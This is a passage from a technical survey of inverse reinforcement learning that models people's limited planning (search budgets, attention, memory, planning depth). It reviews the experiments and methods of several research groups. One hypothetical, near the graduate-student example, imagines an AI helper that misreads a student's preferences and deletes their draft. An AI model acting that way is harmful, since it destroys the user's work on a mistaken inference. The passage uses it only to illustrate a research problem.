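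The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that examines promising states first. For each state $x$, it adds the cost $c(x)$ of getting there to a rough estimate $h(x)$ of the remaining cost, called a heuristic. The next state to examine is drawn with probability

$$P(x)\propto e^{-(c(x)+h(x))/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets the noise. This looks like the Boltzmann formula, but the randomness affects which states the person considers, and the person then follows the resulting plan exactly. With $\tau=0.1$, the usual setting, a state that looks one step better is 22,000 times as likely to come next. Most mistakes therefore come from a small budget or a misleading heuristic.

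One test problem is a maze with three gems, locked doors, and keys that each work once. The heuristic measures the distance to a gem and ignores the doors. In one example, an agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door instead of collecting two more keys, and then can never reach the gem. A Bayesian IRL learner infers that the agent most likely wanted the red gem. A learner with the limited-search model infers the blue one, because a short search guided by distance would lead to this mistake.

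The learner's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of hypotheses, called particles, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each observed action, it reweights the particles by how well they predicted that action. It runs a new search for a particle only when that particle's plan has run out or no longer fits the situation. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies them and drops unlikely ones. It can also bring back a dropped goal, or revise a plan from about the point where the plan stopped matching the behaviour.

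This saves computation because the learner never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with Bayesian IRL on the gem maze and three other problems. In *Taxi*, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. In *Block Words*, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In *Intrusion Detection*, an attacker pursues one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, with the average computing time per action in brackets. The last column covers a version of Bayesian IRL that received the paths in advance, so it could focus its calculations on the relevant states.

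| Problem | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Gem maze | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block Words | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

The methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so their running times are only roughly comparable, but the search-based method did less work. In the gem maze, it examined about 2,100 states, while ordinary Bayesian IRL examined 250,000.

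The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for the limited-search model. Ordinary Bayesian IRL scored no better than chance on two problems because its calculations had not converged, so those scores don't show whether people plan as it assumes. When given the paths, it ranked the true goal first more often than the search-based method on all four problems. The search-based method usually did better after a quarter of the actions, and it was more confident in the true goal on every problem except *Taxi*. Some of that difference in confidence comes from the settings. With a reward of 1 for the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann model makes a step towards the goal at most 1.2 times as likely as a step back, so no single step is strong evidence.

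A supplementary comparison used an older method from plan-recognition research, which assumes that a plan's probability falls exponentially as it gets longer than the best plan. It needed up to 30 times as much computation, but on imperfect paths it ranked the true goal first more often than the search-based method on all four problems. The limited-search model generated those paths, so exact inference with that model would do best on average. The search-based method therefore probably lost accuracy because it used only ten particles per goal. The older method fails when an agent makes its goal impossible, as in the gem maze, because it assumes that the goal can always still be reached. Most of the test problems don't allow such failures, so the averages don't reflect the search-based method's main advantage.

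In a later version of the model, described in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the agent uses a limited number of search steps to estimate the cost of each action, then chooses among the actions with the Boltzmann formula. The learner no longer needs a fixed list of goals. If it sees the agent put the letter "i" on top of "n", for example, it may propose "pink" as the word the agent is spelling.

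### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two other kinds of mistake to the model. The agent may temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or may take a different action from the one it planned. They also tested whether people make the same inferences as the model. Participants watched animations of an agent, said at intervals which goal they thought most likely, and earned more money the better they did.

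In the gem maze, the average judgements of 18 people correlated at 0.87 with the full model's. When an agent wasted a key on its way to the red gem, people recognised its goal as soon as the door opened, even though the gem was now out of reach. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still get. In *Block Words*, the correlation was 0.86 with 27 people. After the agent spelled "paer", people inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from there.

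The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model in the gem maze when the agent took only a few wrong steps. In *Block Words*, its inferences also matched people's well when the agent's plans were short-sighted. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the agent could undo those mistakes in one or two moves, so they looked like random slips. Modelling the search seems most useful when a planning mistake lasts a long time or can't be undone.

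Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise its agreement with people. The full model had more settings to adjust, but its advantage held over most of the settings they tried, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Like the earlier experiments on temptation and doughnut shops, these experiments measure whether a model reasons as people do. Participants correctly identified slips in carrying out a plan only 20 percent of the time, so people's ability to infer goals doesn't seem to depend on diagnosing the mistake.

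### Scoring every budget at once

These methods choose among a list of goals. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead set out to infer numerical rewards together with a distribution of search budgets for each person or group. If $b$ is the budget, $\eta$ describes how often a person uses each budget, and $\pi_b$ is the policy that a search with that budget produces, then the probability of an action is

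$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_b P(b\mid\eta)\,\pi_b(a\mid s;R).$$

The learner looks for the $R$ and $\eta$ that make the observed actions most probable. Normally this requires running the planner separately for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid the extra work by using "anytime" algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search six steps deep has already searched to depths one to five, so if the learner saves the result at each stage, it can score all six budgets by running only the deepest search.

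The snack-and-meal line shows why the sum helps. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to planning depths of four and six, and models each episode as a Boltzmann choice with $\beta=1$. From the original start, a person who plans to depth four can't see the meal, and takes the snack with probability 0.69 whatever the meal is worth. At depth six, the probability is 0.57 if the meal is worth 1 and 0.01 if it is worth 10. Averaging over the depths gives 0.63 for a meal worth 1 and 0.35 for a meal worth 10, so a trip to the snack favours the false value, 1, by only 1.8 to 1, compared with 52 to 1 if the learner assumes full planning.

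When both destinations are four steps away, a trip to the meal favours the true value by 2 to 1 at either depth. Together, the two episodes slightly favour the true value. If the person repeats them ten times, a learner that also adjusts the weights will put all the weight on a depth of four and favour the true value by about 1,000 to 1. But this depends on knowing $\beta$, because with very little noise, a full planner who values the meal at 1.2 would explain the same choices equally well.

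Kim and colleagues use a similar mixture of planning depths for pedestrians and drivers, with weights that vary with the situation.

Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, used a heuristic to judge the positions they reached, and chose among moves with some noise. The learner knew the search method and the form of the heuristic. The other two tests used human data from chess and a reference game. The task was to predict the next action in the maze and in chess, and the colour a speaker had in mind in the reference game. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

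| Test | No search or extra reasoning | Other fitted parameter | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 20 | 44 |
| Reference game, grouped by skill | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Reference game, grouped by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 42.06 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | 42.06 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

The maze experiment gave the new method an advantage because the data came from exactly the model that the learner assumed. The alternatives were also weak. Choosing among the four directions at random would be right 25 percent of the time, more often than the Boltzmann model with fitted noise (20 percent) or a search with a fixed depth of 20 (16 percent). The Boltzmann model scored each direction by the best exit it could lead to, without counting the steps. If an agent can turn round, every direction leads to the best exit, so this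 score does little to distinguish them.

The method recovered the agents' search budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining prediction errors entirely to the inferred rewards. The maze results are therefore good evidence that a learner can infer a search budget when it knows the search method, but they also show that the inferred rewards can be wrong even when the budget is right.

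In the reference game, a speaker sees three colours and must describe one so that a listener can pick it out. If two of the colours are purple, the speaker might call the bluer one "blue". The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret or choose words. In data from 948 games, inferring this budget hardly changed the accuracy. When the games were grouped by difficulty, the model that inferred the budget did slightly worse than a listener that took every description literally. The inferred budgets were still plausible, because the weakest pairs of players appeared to speak literally and stronger pairs appeared to do some extra reasoning.

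For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. The budget is the number of positions it explores. The alternative in the table is a fitted constant that controls how much the search explores unfamiliar moves, rather than Boltzmann noise. Inferring the budget improved the accuracy of move predictions by 0.4 percentage points when players were grouped by rating.

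The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, although the model had no information about which groups should think more. This suggests that the budgets reflect how much people search. The result is not evidence about inferring rewards, because the model assumes that every player wants to win and learned how to value positions from a separate set of games.

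### Limits on attention and memory

A person can also simplify a problem before searching for a solution. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and then plans perfectly as if the others weren't there. The driver selects a set of objects $C$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(C\mid s)\propto \exp\!\big(V(s,\pi_C)-|C|+H(C)\big).$$

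Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the driver would do by planning with only those objects, $|C|$ is their number, and $H(C)$ is a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. Someone who has always driven in a warm climate might be biased against noticing ice. The learner observes the driving but not which objects the driver noticed, so it sums over every possible set of objects, much as Jacob and colleagues sum over budgets.

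Ordinary IRL failed to imitate such a driver, even with the bonus it wrongly inferred for driving over ice. The driver tended to overlook ice, where the car slipped sideways 40 percent of the time. The IRL learner could also adjust the driver's assumed noise, discount factor and rate of random choice, but no combination reproduced the driving. The best combination produced driving that was too erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination. It also produced routes mainly over the first of two patches of ice, whereas the real driver went over both about equally often.

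The researchers looked for a scenario where this would happen, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. The learner's reward was also quite restricted. With the construction that Rawat and Rust describe, a learner that could assign a separate reward to every action in every state could reproduce how often the driver took each action, but that reward would not explain the driver's inattention.

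To check that a learner can recover such biases, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers in 25 scenarios. The learner estimated the biases about ice and cones well, but did worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers usually noticed parked cars whatever their bias. The same problem could affect estimates of other planning limits, because people may search harder when a mistake would be serious. In a more realistic simulator with traffic recorded on real roads, the learner could infer three other biases from 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver.

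Those tests gave the learner the true reward, so it had to infer only the bias. The researchers leave inferring the reward and the bias together to future work, along with tests on human drivers and on drivers whose attention shifts during a journey.

Memory can be modelled in a similar way. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) simulate people who navigate while gradually forgetting what they have seen, and who act optimally on what they remember. Their method estimates a person's beliefs and rate of forgetting as the person acts, and could recover that rate from fewer than 100 steps. However, the learner and the person both know how actions change the world, and Zhu, Katt and Kaski acknowledge that their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

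A learner can estimate a planning limit only in tasks where it affects behaviour. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, choose tasks by how much each is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about a person's planning horizon and memory. Their simulated people pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path through it, so the learner sees part of the search as well as the final choice. No tree was best by every measure, and the one expected to provide the most information did not necessarily let the learner recover the limits most accurately.

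### Comparing a demonstration with other plans

A planner can help explain behaviour even if the learner doesn't infer a search budget. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task and has to work out the intention behind them. A vision-language model proposes explanations as short programs, such as "put the utensils in the pot in size order". A planner then checks how reasonable the demonstration would be if each explanation were true. A detour suggests that the detour itself was part of the goal, but only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better.

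The score uses the Boltzmann formula twice, once for the choice of strategy and once for the movements that carry it out. It measures a strategy's cost by

$$F=-\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\,e^{-\beta c_j}\Big),$$

where the planner tries $N$ ways of carrying out the strategy, $c_j$ is the cost of attempt $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that 1 in 100 attempts at one strategy works, at a cost of 1, while half the attempts at another work, at a cost of 2. With $\beta=1$ at both levels, the model predicts that people will choose the second strategy 95 percent of the time, even though the first is cheaper when it works. This makes a good option less likely if it is hard to carry out, which the usual Boltzmann model doesn't do. It still has no limit on how far ahead the demonstrator looks.

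Zandonati and colleagues compared their system with one that proposed explanations in the same way but didn't score them with a planner. In simulated tasks that mainly involved moving objects to certain places, the full system succeeded in new scenes 59 percent of the time after three demonstrations, against 22 percent without the score. In the real-robot tasks, the rates were 57 and 10 percent, but there were only four tasks. The comparison shows that scoring explanations with a planner helps, but not whether allowing for imperfect planning helps, because no version of the score assumed perfect planning.

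### When the learner assumes the wrong search

All of these models infer the limit on a person's search but assume which search procedure the person uses. A learner that uses one of them could therefore replace the wrong assumption that people plan optimally with a wrong assumption about how they search.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested some errors of this kind. In one test, simulated agents examined eight states on average. A learner that assumed an average of 38 states ranked the true goal first 53 percent of the time in the gem maze, compared with 73 percent for a learner that assumed the correct average. In *Block Words*, the figures were 70 and 80 percent.

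Assuming the wrong heuristic could reduce accuracy more. The agents in *Block Words* normally used a fairly good estimate of how many moves remained. When the learner wrongly assumed that they counted only the unfinished parts of the goal, its accuracy fell from 77 to 33 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing. In the gem maze, confusing two measures of distance changed accuracy by at most ten percentage points. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether an observer needs a good model of other people's heuristics to infer their goals.

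The method did reasonably well on real people, whose search procedure nobody knew. Five people solved the gem maze and *Block Words* with goals the researchers gave them. The learner ranked the right goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in *Block Words*. This is some of the most useful evidence here because the behaviour was human and the goals were known, but the sample was small and the test didn't include a Boltzmann learner for comparison.

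In all these tests, the learner picks a goal from a short list. Inferring how much someone values each goal is harder, and treating the search budget as unknown may not prevent errors if the learner assumes the wrong search procedure. Suppose the snack is four steps to the left and the meal is four steps to the right. A person who always looks left first and stops searching when they find food will take the snack every time, even if they value the meal ten times as much.

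A learner assumes that this person looks equally far in both directions and tries to infer how far. If the person looked only three steps ahead, they would see no food at the start and would be equally likely to step left or right. The chance of going left ten times in a row would then be about 1 in 1,000. The learner therefore concludes that the person looks at least four steps ahead, has seen the meal, and likes it no more than the snack. More data only makes the learner more certain of this.

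The learner could add up the probabilities for several search procedures as well as several budgets. That would take a separate calculation for each procedure and help only if one of them was close to the true one. To find out how close it needs to be, researchers could simulate people who search one way, infer their rewards with a model that searches another way, and measure the error. Jacob and colleagues didn't do this in their maze, where the learner was given the search method, and couldn't do it with their human data, where the true search method was unknown. The attention and memory studies also tested their learners on people simulated with the same kind of model the learners assumed.

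## Planning depth estimated from human behaviour

A learner that allows for limited planning can help only if people plan roughly as it assumes. To study how far ahead people plan, psychologists set tasks with known rewards, so they have to infer only the planning. Researchers have also fitted IRL models with limited planning to records of human behaviour, where the true reward is usually unknown. Most of the results from these models concern how well they predict actions.

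### Searches that stop at a loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers made sequences of two to eight moves and tried to earn as much as possible. The largest gain was always 140, while the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Large gains often came right after large losses.

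Someone who searches every sequence will accept a loss of 100 to reach a gain of 140, because the total is 40. Volunteers often refused such sequences. Huys and colleagues explain this by "pruning", which means that people tend to stop searching a sequence when they reach a large loss, so they never consider the gain that follows. If the search stops at the loss with probability $p$, the sequence is worth $-100+140(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is above 0.29.

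A model based on full search correctly predicted 77 percent of the volunteers' moves, and the best model predicted 91 percent. In the best model, the search could stop after any move, with a separate stopping probability after large losses, and boxes that had paid well before had an extra attraction. The estimated probability of stopping was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 volunteers. Stopping the search at a large loss, called pruning, did not reduce the total people could win in the group with losses of 140, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss. Pruning greatly reduced that total in the group with losses of 70, yet people there pruned just as much.

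A learner that assumed full search would have to attribute these choices to a strong dislike of losses. The loss of 100 would have to count as 240 for the sequence above to look as bad as it does to someone who ignores the gain. Huys and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the value of each gain and loss vary. The full-search model still fitted poorly, and adding pruning improved the fit. Volunteers seemed to weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but adding this difference to the best model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

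The experiment could distinguish a planning limit from a preference because the same loss appeared in many sequences. For example, volunteers accepted a loss of 70 at the start of a three-move sequence but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence. A fixed dislike of losses does not easily explain this difference.

Limited depth doesn't explain every mistake in this task. From one box, volunteers with a single move left could gain 20 or lose 20. They took the loss on about 40 percent of these occasions, apparently because the losing move led to a box that had often been a step towards the large gain. Looking one move ahead was enough to avoid this mistake, so a learner that treated short planning depth as the only source of error would still misread it.

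### Time pressure, expertise and harder problems

Planning depth also varies with the circumstances. Kim and colleagues cite a three-stage choice task in which Keramati and colleagues (2016) found shallower planning under time pressure. A weighted mixture of planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single depth. In Keramati and colleagues' model, people use values learned from past outcomes to estimate what lies beyond their planning depth. A similar addition didn't improve Huys and colleagues' model, so people may estimate these later outcomes in some tasks and ignore them in others.

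Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, fitted a search model to people's moves in a version of four-in-a-row. The board has 36 squares, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a version of the model that searches about five moves deep, with settings estimated from players who had practised for hours. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that models of this kind describe play well both in the laboratory and online.

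The estimated depth rose with expertise, then levelled off close to older estimates for chess, in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average. However, another study put the figure for grandmasters at 13.8. Search budgets inferred from chess games also rose with the player's rating. A reward learner that assumed a beginner planned as deeply as an expert could infer from a missed threat that the beginner didn't mind losing.

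Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked whether people plan further ahead when a problem requires it. They analysed 65 people who had each tried at least 80 of 90 puzzles on a phone. Each puzzle showed a grid with four to eight gems, and the player had 60 seconds to trace a path through all of them without visiting any point twice. Planning depth is the number of gems a person plans to collect before planning again. A planner can solve a puzzle of depth five if it considers five gems, but always reaches a dead end if it considers fewer.

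Eluchans and colleagues compared the players with eight planners, one for each depth, by how many gems they collected before first turning back. For each group of puzzles, the planner with exactly the required depth was most often the best match to the players. The pattern was the same when the gems were worth double, so there was no sign that people planned further for a larger reward.

The evidence for this adjustment is weaker once the planners can make random errors. Adding errors improved the fit. A planner that adjusted its depth still fitted better than most fixed-depth planners, but no better than one that always considered eight gems. Some players may therefore have planned far ahead every time and made errors on the harder puzzles. The best-fitting error rate also rose with the required depth, so a noise level measured on easy puzzles would be too low for hard ones. Errors at a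 constant rate fitted the players better than Boltzmann errors did.

The players also favoured points with many well-connected neighbours, even when another path was shorter, perhaps to avoid getting stuck. A learner that assumed they would take the shortest path might wrongly infer from this habit that they liked those points.

In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, models that planned ahead explained people's maze searches better than short-sighted rules did, so the findings above don't mean that people merely follow such rules. But a single fixed depth for each person is probably too simple.

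### A ten-step horizon on the road map

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning for the Google Maps application described at the start. The road network had 200 million states, most of them ordinary stretches of road. To explain a trip, a learner has to compare it with the routes the driver didn't take. Finding only the best route is faster than considering all of them, so the method considers all routes for the next $H$ steps and only the best route after that.

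It begins with $v_0(s)$, the total reward of the best route from state $s$ to the destination. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the best path through a network, computes this quickly. The method then repeats the following calculation for $h=1,\dots,H$, where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+v_{h-1}(s'),\qquad v_h(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)}.$$

The modelled driver makes Boltzmann choices based on $Q_H$ for $H$ steps, then follows the best route to the destination. With $H=0$, the driver always takes the best route. With $H=1$, the driver weighs each turn by the best route that follows it, as in the ordinary Boltzmann model. With no limit on $H$, the result is the "soft" model, in which every possible route contributes to the value of a turn.

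Rewards beyond the horizon still count in full here, because $v_0$ includes the whole of the best remaining route, so the horizon does not limit foresight. On the snack-and-meal line, this planner would usually head for the meal at any horizon, so the model couldn't explain someone who took the snack because the meal was out of view. Barnes and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one, by MacGlashan and Littman (2015), that assumes zero reward beyond the horizon.

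In tests on nine cities, a horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 percent faster than with the standard soft model. With the most detailed reward function, the new method predicted 50.3 percent of driving routes exactly, a tiny gain over the soft model (50.1 percent) and the ordinary Boltzmann model (49.9 percent). The reward function mattered far more. Replacing a simple weighted sum of road features with a neural network plus a separate adjustment for every stretch of road raised the new method's accuracy from 45.5 to 50.3 percent. Little of the large improvement over Google's hand-tuned routes therefore came from the horizon.

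Barnes and colleagues introduced the horizon to reduce computation. They suggested a psychological reason only after finding that ten steps worked best: people may consider all routes within some distance and approximate beyond it. They didn't test this, and other explanations are possible. The soft model had numerical problems when rewards were close to zero, which a finite horizon avoids. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so the app had already done some of their planning.

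The inferred rewards weren't always preferences either. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the learner added a large bonus to the gated stretch. The bonus corrects the map error and improves route suggestions, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer that stretch. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards they infer will not reflect what users want.

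### One reward and several planning depths

Kim and colleagues' method, state-conditional adversarial IRL, assumes that people have limited foresight. Earlier work often represented differences in foresight by giving each person a different discount factor. State-conditional adversarial IRL instead gives each person one reward function and four policies with different planning depths. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for people crossing a simulated road, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway.

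Training has two stages. In the first, the method adjusts the reward function to distinguish the person's actions from those of four equally weighted policies, and each policy in turn learns to earn more of this reward. A policy of depth $h$ adds up the rewards of the next $h$ steps and uses its own estimate of what follows. In the second stage, the reward and the policies stay fixed while a small neural network, the router, learns how much weight to give each depth in each state. The predicted probability of an action is the weighted average of its probabilities across the depths, as in Jacob and colleagues' model of search budgets.

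A lower discount factor could not replace these depths, because it still gives some weight to every distant reward. A policy of depth five explicitly counts rewards only through the fifth step, although its estimate of later value may reflect rewards beyond that.

A search that stops at random is closer to discounting. In one of the simpler models Huys and colleagues tried, the search stops after each move with the same probability $q$ and counts all later rewards as zero. Averaged over many searches, a reward $t$ moves after the first is weighted by $(1-q)^t$, which is exponential discounting with a factor of $1-q$. A discount factor can therefore represent the average foresight of someone whose planning depth varies in this way, though in any one search a distant reward counts either fully or not at all.

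### What the depths add to prediction

Kim and colleagues tested their method on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training. The table gives the percentage of actions that each model predicted correctly for the 52 people in the road-crossing task and the 47 in the driving task. The standard method is adversarial IRL without a planning limit.

| Model | Road crossing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
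| Standard method | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Several depths, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Several depths, weights set by the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Direct imitation without a reward | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Much of the improvement in road crossing came with a single planning depth of five steps. In driving, more of it came from combining depths and changing their weights with the situation. However, the single-depth policies came from the same joint training as the others, so comparing them with the standard method doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter horizon. The standard method also differed in having a shaping term, but removing it changed the method's accuracy by less than two percentage points in either task.

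A further test on the driving data compared ways of weighting the same four policies. In one training run, the standard method was right 62.4 percent of the time, the four policies with equal weights 68.8 percent, and the full method 72.0 percent. Two-thirds of the gain therefore required no estimate of how far ahead anyone was planning, and combining any four reasonably different policies might have produced some of it. None of the comparison models learns a reward and combines several policies without a planning limit, so the results don't show how much the depths themselves contribute.

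Participants in the driving task left their speed and lane unchanged in 79.4 percent of the test steps, so always predicting "no change" would match direct imitation's accuracy and beat every other model in the table. Accuracy is a crude measure when one action is so common. The full method improved on the standard one by other measures, such as the probability it gave to people's actual actions, but direct imitation did better still by that measure in both tasks.

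It is also unclear whether the inferred depths measure foresight. Near a car, the router gave more weight to short depths in the crossing task and to long ones in the driving task. When Kim and colleagues simulated pedestrians with known routers, their method ranked the pedestrians by how much their depth changed near cars, and this ranking closely matched the true one (a rank correlation of 0.90). But the simulated pedestrians used the method's own policies, so this tests only the second stage of training. The ranking of real drivers by this change was barely reproducible, with correlations of about 0.2 between training runs.

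The inferred depths were somewhat related to questionnaire scores. In the crossing task, people whose depth varied more tended to report less anxiety, but the association was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score. A simulation in which depth never depended on the situation produced a similar correlation. In the driving task, more impulsive people shifted further towards long depths near the car ahead, and this association was stronger after controlling for score. Kim and colleagues describe the depth as a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting the same people under time pressure.

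### Better predictions from a similar reward

Prediction improved, but the inferred reward stayed close to the standard method's. The reward was already fixed when the router's training began, so any accuracy the router added, such as the last three percentage points in the crossing task, was a gain in prediction only.

Both methods also started with some information about the goal, so the agreement between their rewards is less informative. Their policies received a fixed penalty for collisions and, in the crossing task, a fixed bonus for reaching the other side. The learned reward only had to account for the rest of people's behaviour.

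Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the person was on the road and how close the cars were. Both methods inferred a higher reward for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, although people waited more often in six of them, so the inferred rewards weren't simply copies of behaviour. One would expect this if people value progress but wait when moving is dangerous. Checking whether the methods inferred the right value for progress would require a known reward.

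### Tasks with assigned rewards

Researchers can't check inferred rewards against the true ones in real trips and everyday choices, but in an experiment they can assign the reward and hide it from the learner, as Ghosal and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues' crossing task comes close to this design. Participants earned 5 points for each unit of progress and 50 for each second left at the end, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the car's colour. Their scores also determined a cash bonus. Researchers could remove the fixed rewards from the learner's training and test whether it infers that hitting a red car is ten times as bad as hitting a green one.

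The box task would allow a more direct test of planning depth. One learner could assume full search and another could allow for pruning, and each would infer the gains and losses from the volunteers' moves alone. Comparing their estimates with the assigned amounts would show which learner was closer. Huys and colleagues used similar models with adjustable values, but to compare explanations of the choices rather than to measure errors in the inferred rewards.

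The rewards an experimenter assigns may still differ from what a person pursues. If people really mind a loss 1.4 times as much as an equal gain, a learner that infers this weighting describes them correctly, even though its inferred rewards differ from the assigned ones. Researchers could first measure how each person weighs gains and losses in choices that take only one move, where planning depth can't matter. These choices would have to use unfamiliar boxes, because volunteers sometimes chose a loss on their last move when it led to a box that had been rewarding before.

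The same people could then do the longer task twice, once with plenty of time and once with very little. The amounts at stake would not change, so a learner with a good model of planning should infer the same rewards both times, but a shorter planning depth under time pressure. A learner that assumes full search would probably infer different rewards. If the limited-depth learner did too, its model of how people plan under pressure would be wrong, even if it predicted their moves well.

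## Learning the demonstrator's planner from data

A limited-search model depends on a guess about how people search, and a wrong guess can mislead the learner as badly as assuming perfect planning. A neural network can instead learn from examples how the demonstrator plans, and the learned planner can then be used to infer rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

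They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that can explain errors only by hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helper that relied on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

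### A neural network that plans

Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a design that Tamar, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by starting with a rough estimate of each state's value, then repeatedly putting the latest estimates into the right-hand side of the equation to calculate better ones.

On a grid, the equation's sum over next states covers only neighbouring squares and uses the same weights everywhere. Image-recognition networks do the same calculation, called a convolution, on neighbouring pixels. Tamar and colleagues therefore built each round of value iteration from a convolution, with one set of weights for each action, followed by a maximum over actions.

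The weights represent discounted transition probabilities, and the network can learn them from behaviour. For example, if the demonstrator exaggerates the risk of slipping, the network can learn weights that exaggerate it too. A sharp planning cut-off is harder to represent. The same weights apply in every round, so they tend to shrink distant rewards gradually, as a discount factor does, instead of dropping all rewards after the fourth step.

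### Inferring rewards through the network

The advantage of a neural network is that one can calculate how a small change in any weight or any reward would change the predicted actions. This makes it possible to train either part while holding the other fixed. Let $f_\theta(w,R)$ be the policy that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts for an environment $w$ and a reward function $R$, and let $L$ be the average of minus the log-probability that it gives to the demonstrator's actions. The two operations are

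$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}L\big(f_\theta(w,R)\big)\quad\text{(train the planner)},\qquad \hat R=\arg\min_{R}L\big(f_\theta(w,R)\big)\quad\text{(train the reward)}.$$

Suppose a learner already has a good planner for the person on the snack-and-meal line, including Boltzmann noise with $\beta=1$. The snack is worth 1, both foods are four steps away, and the learner first guesses that the meal is also worth 1. The planner predicts that the person will go to the meal with probability 0.5. If the person does, the slope of $L$ with respect to the meal's value is $-0.5\times0.9^4$, or $-0.33$, so the learner raises its guess to lower the loss.

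If the meal is six steps away and the planner looks only four steps ahead, the slope is zero, so the learner's estimate stays at its starting value.

### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a learner can't infer the reward from any amount of behaviour if it allows every possible planner. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They consider this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts in different kinds of task. Several other attempts to learn people's errors assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly object to this assumption, which someone still learning the task would break.

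Assuming one planner for every task still does not determine the rewards, because a planner that seeks the worst outcome, combined with negated rewards, would fit the behaviour in all the tasks equally well. Shah and colleagues tried two ways to rule out such explanations.

Their first algorithm requires some tasks where the learner knows the reward. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it, and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2020), Shah called this version "unrealistic in practice" but useful for building intuition.

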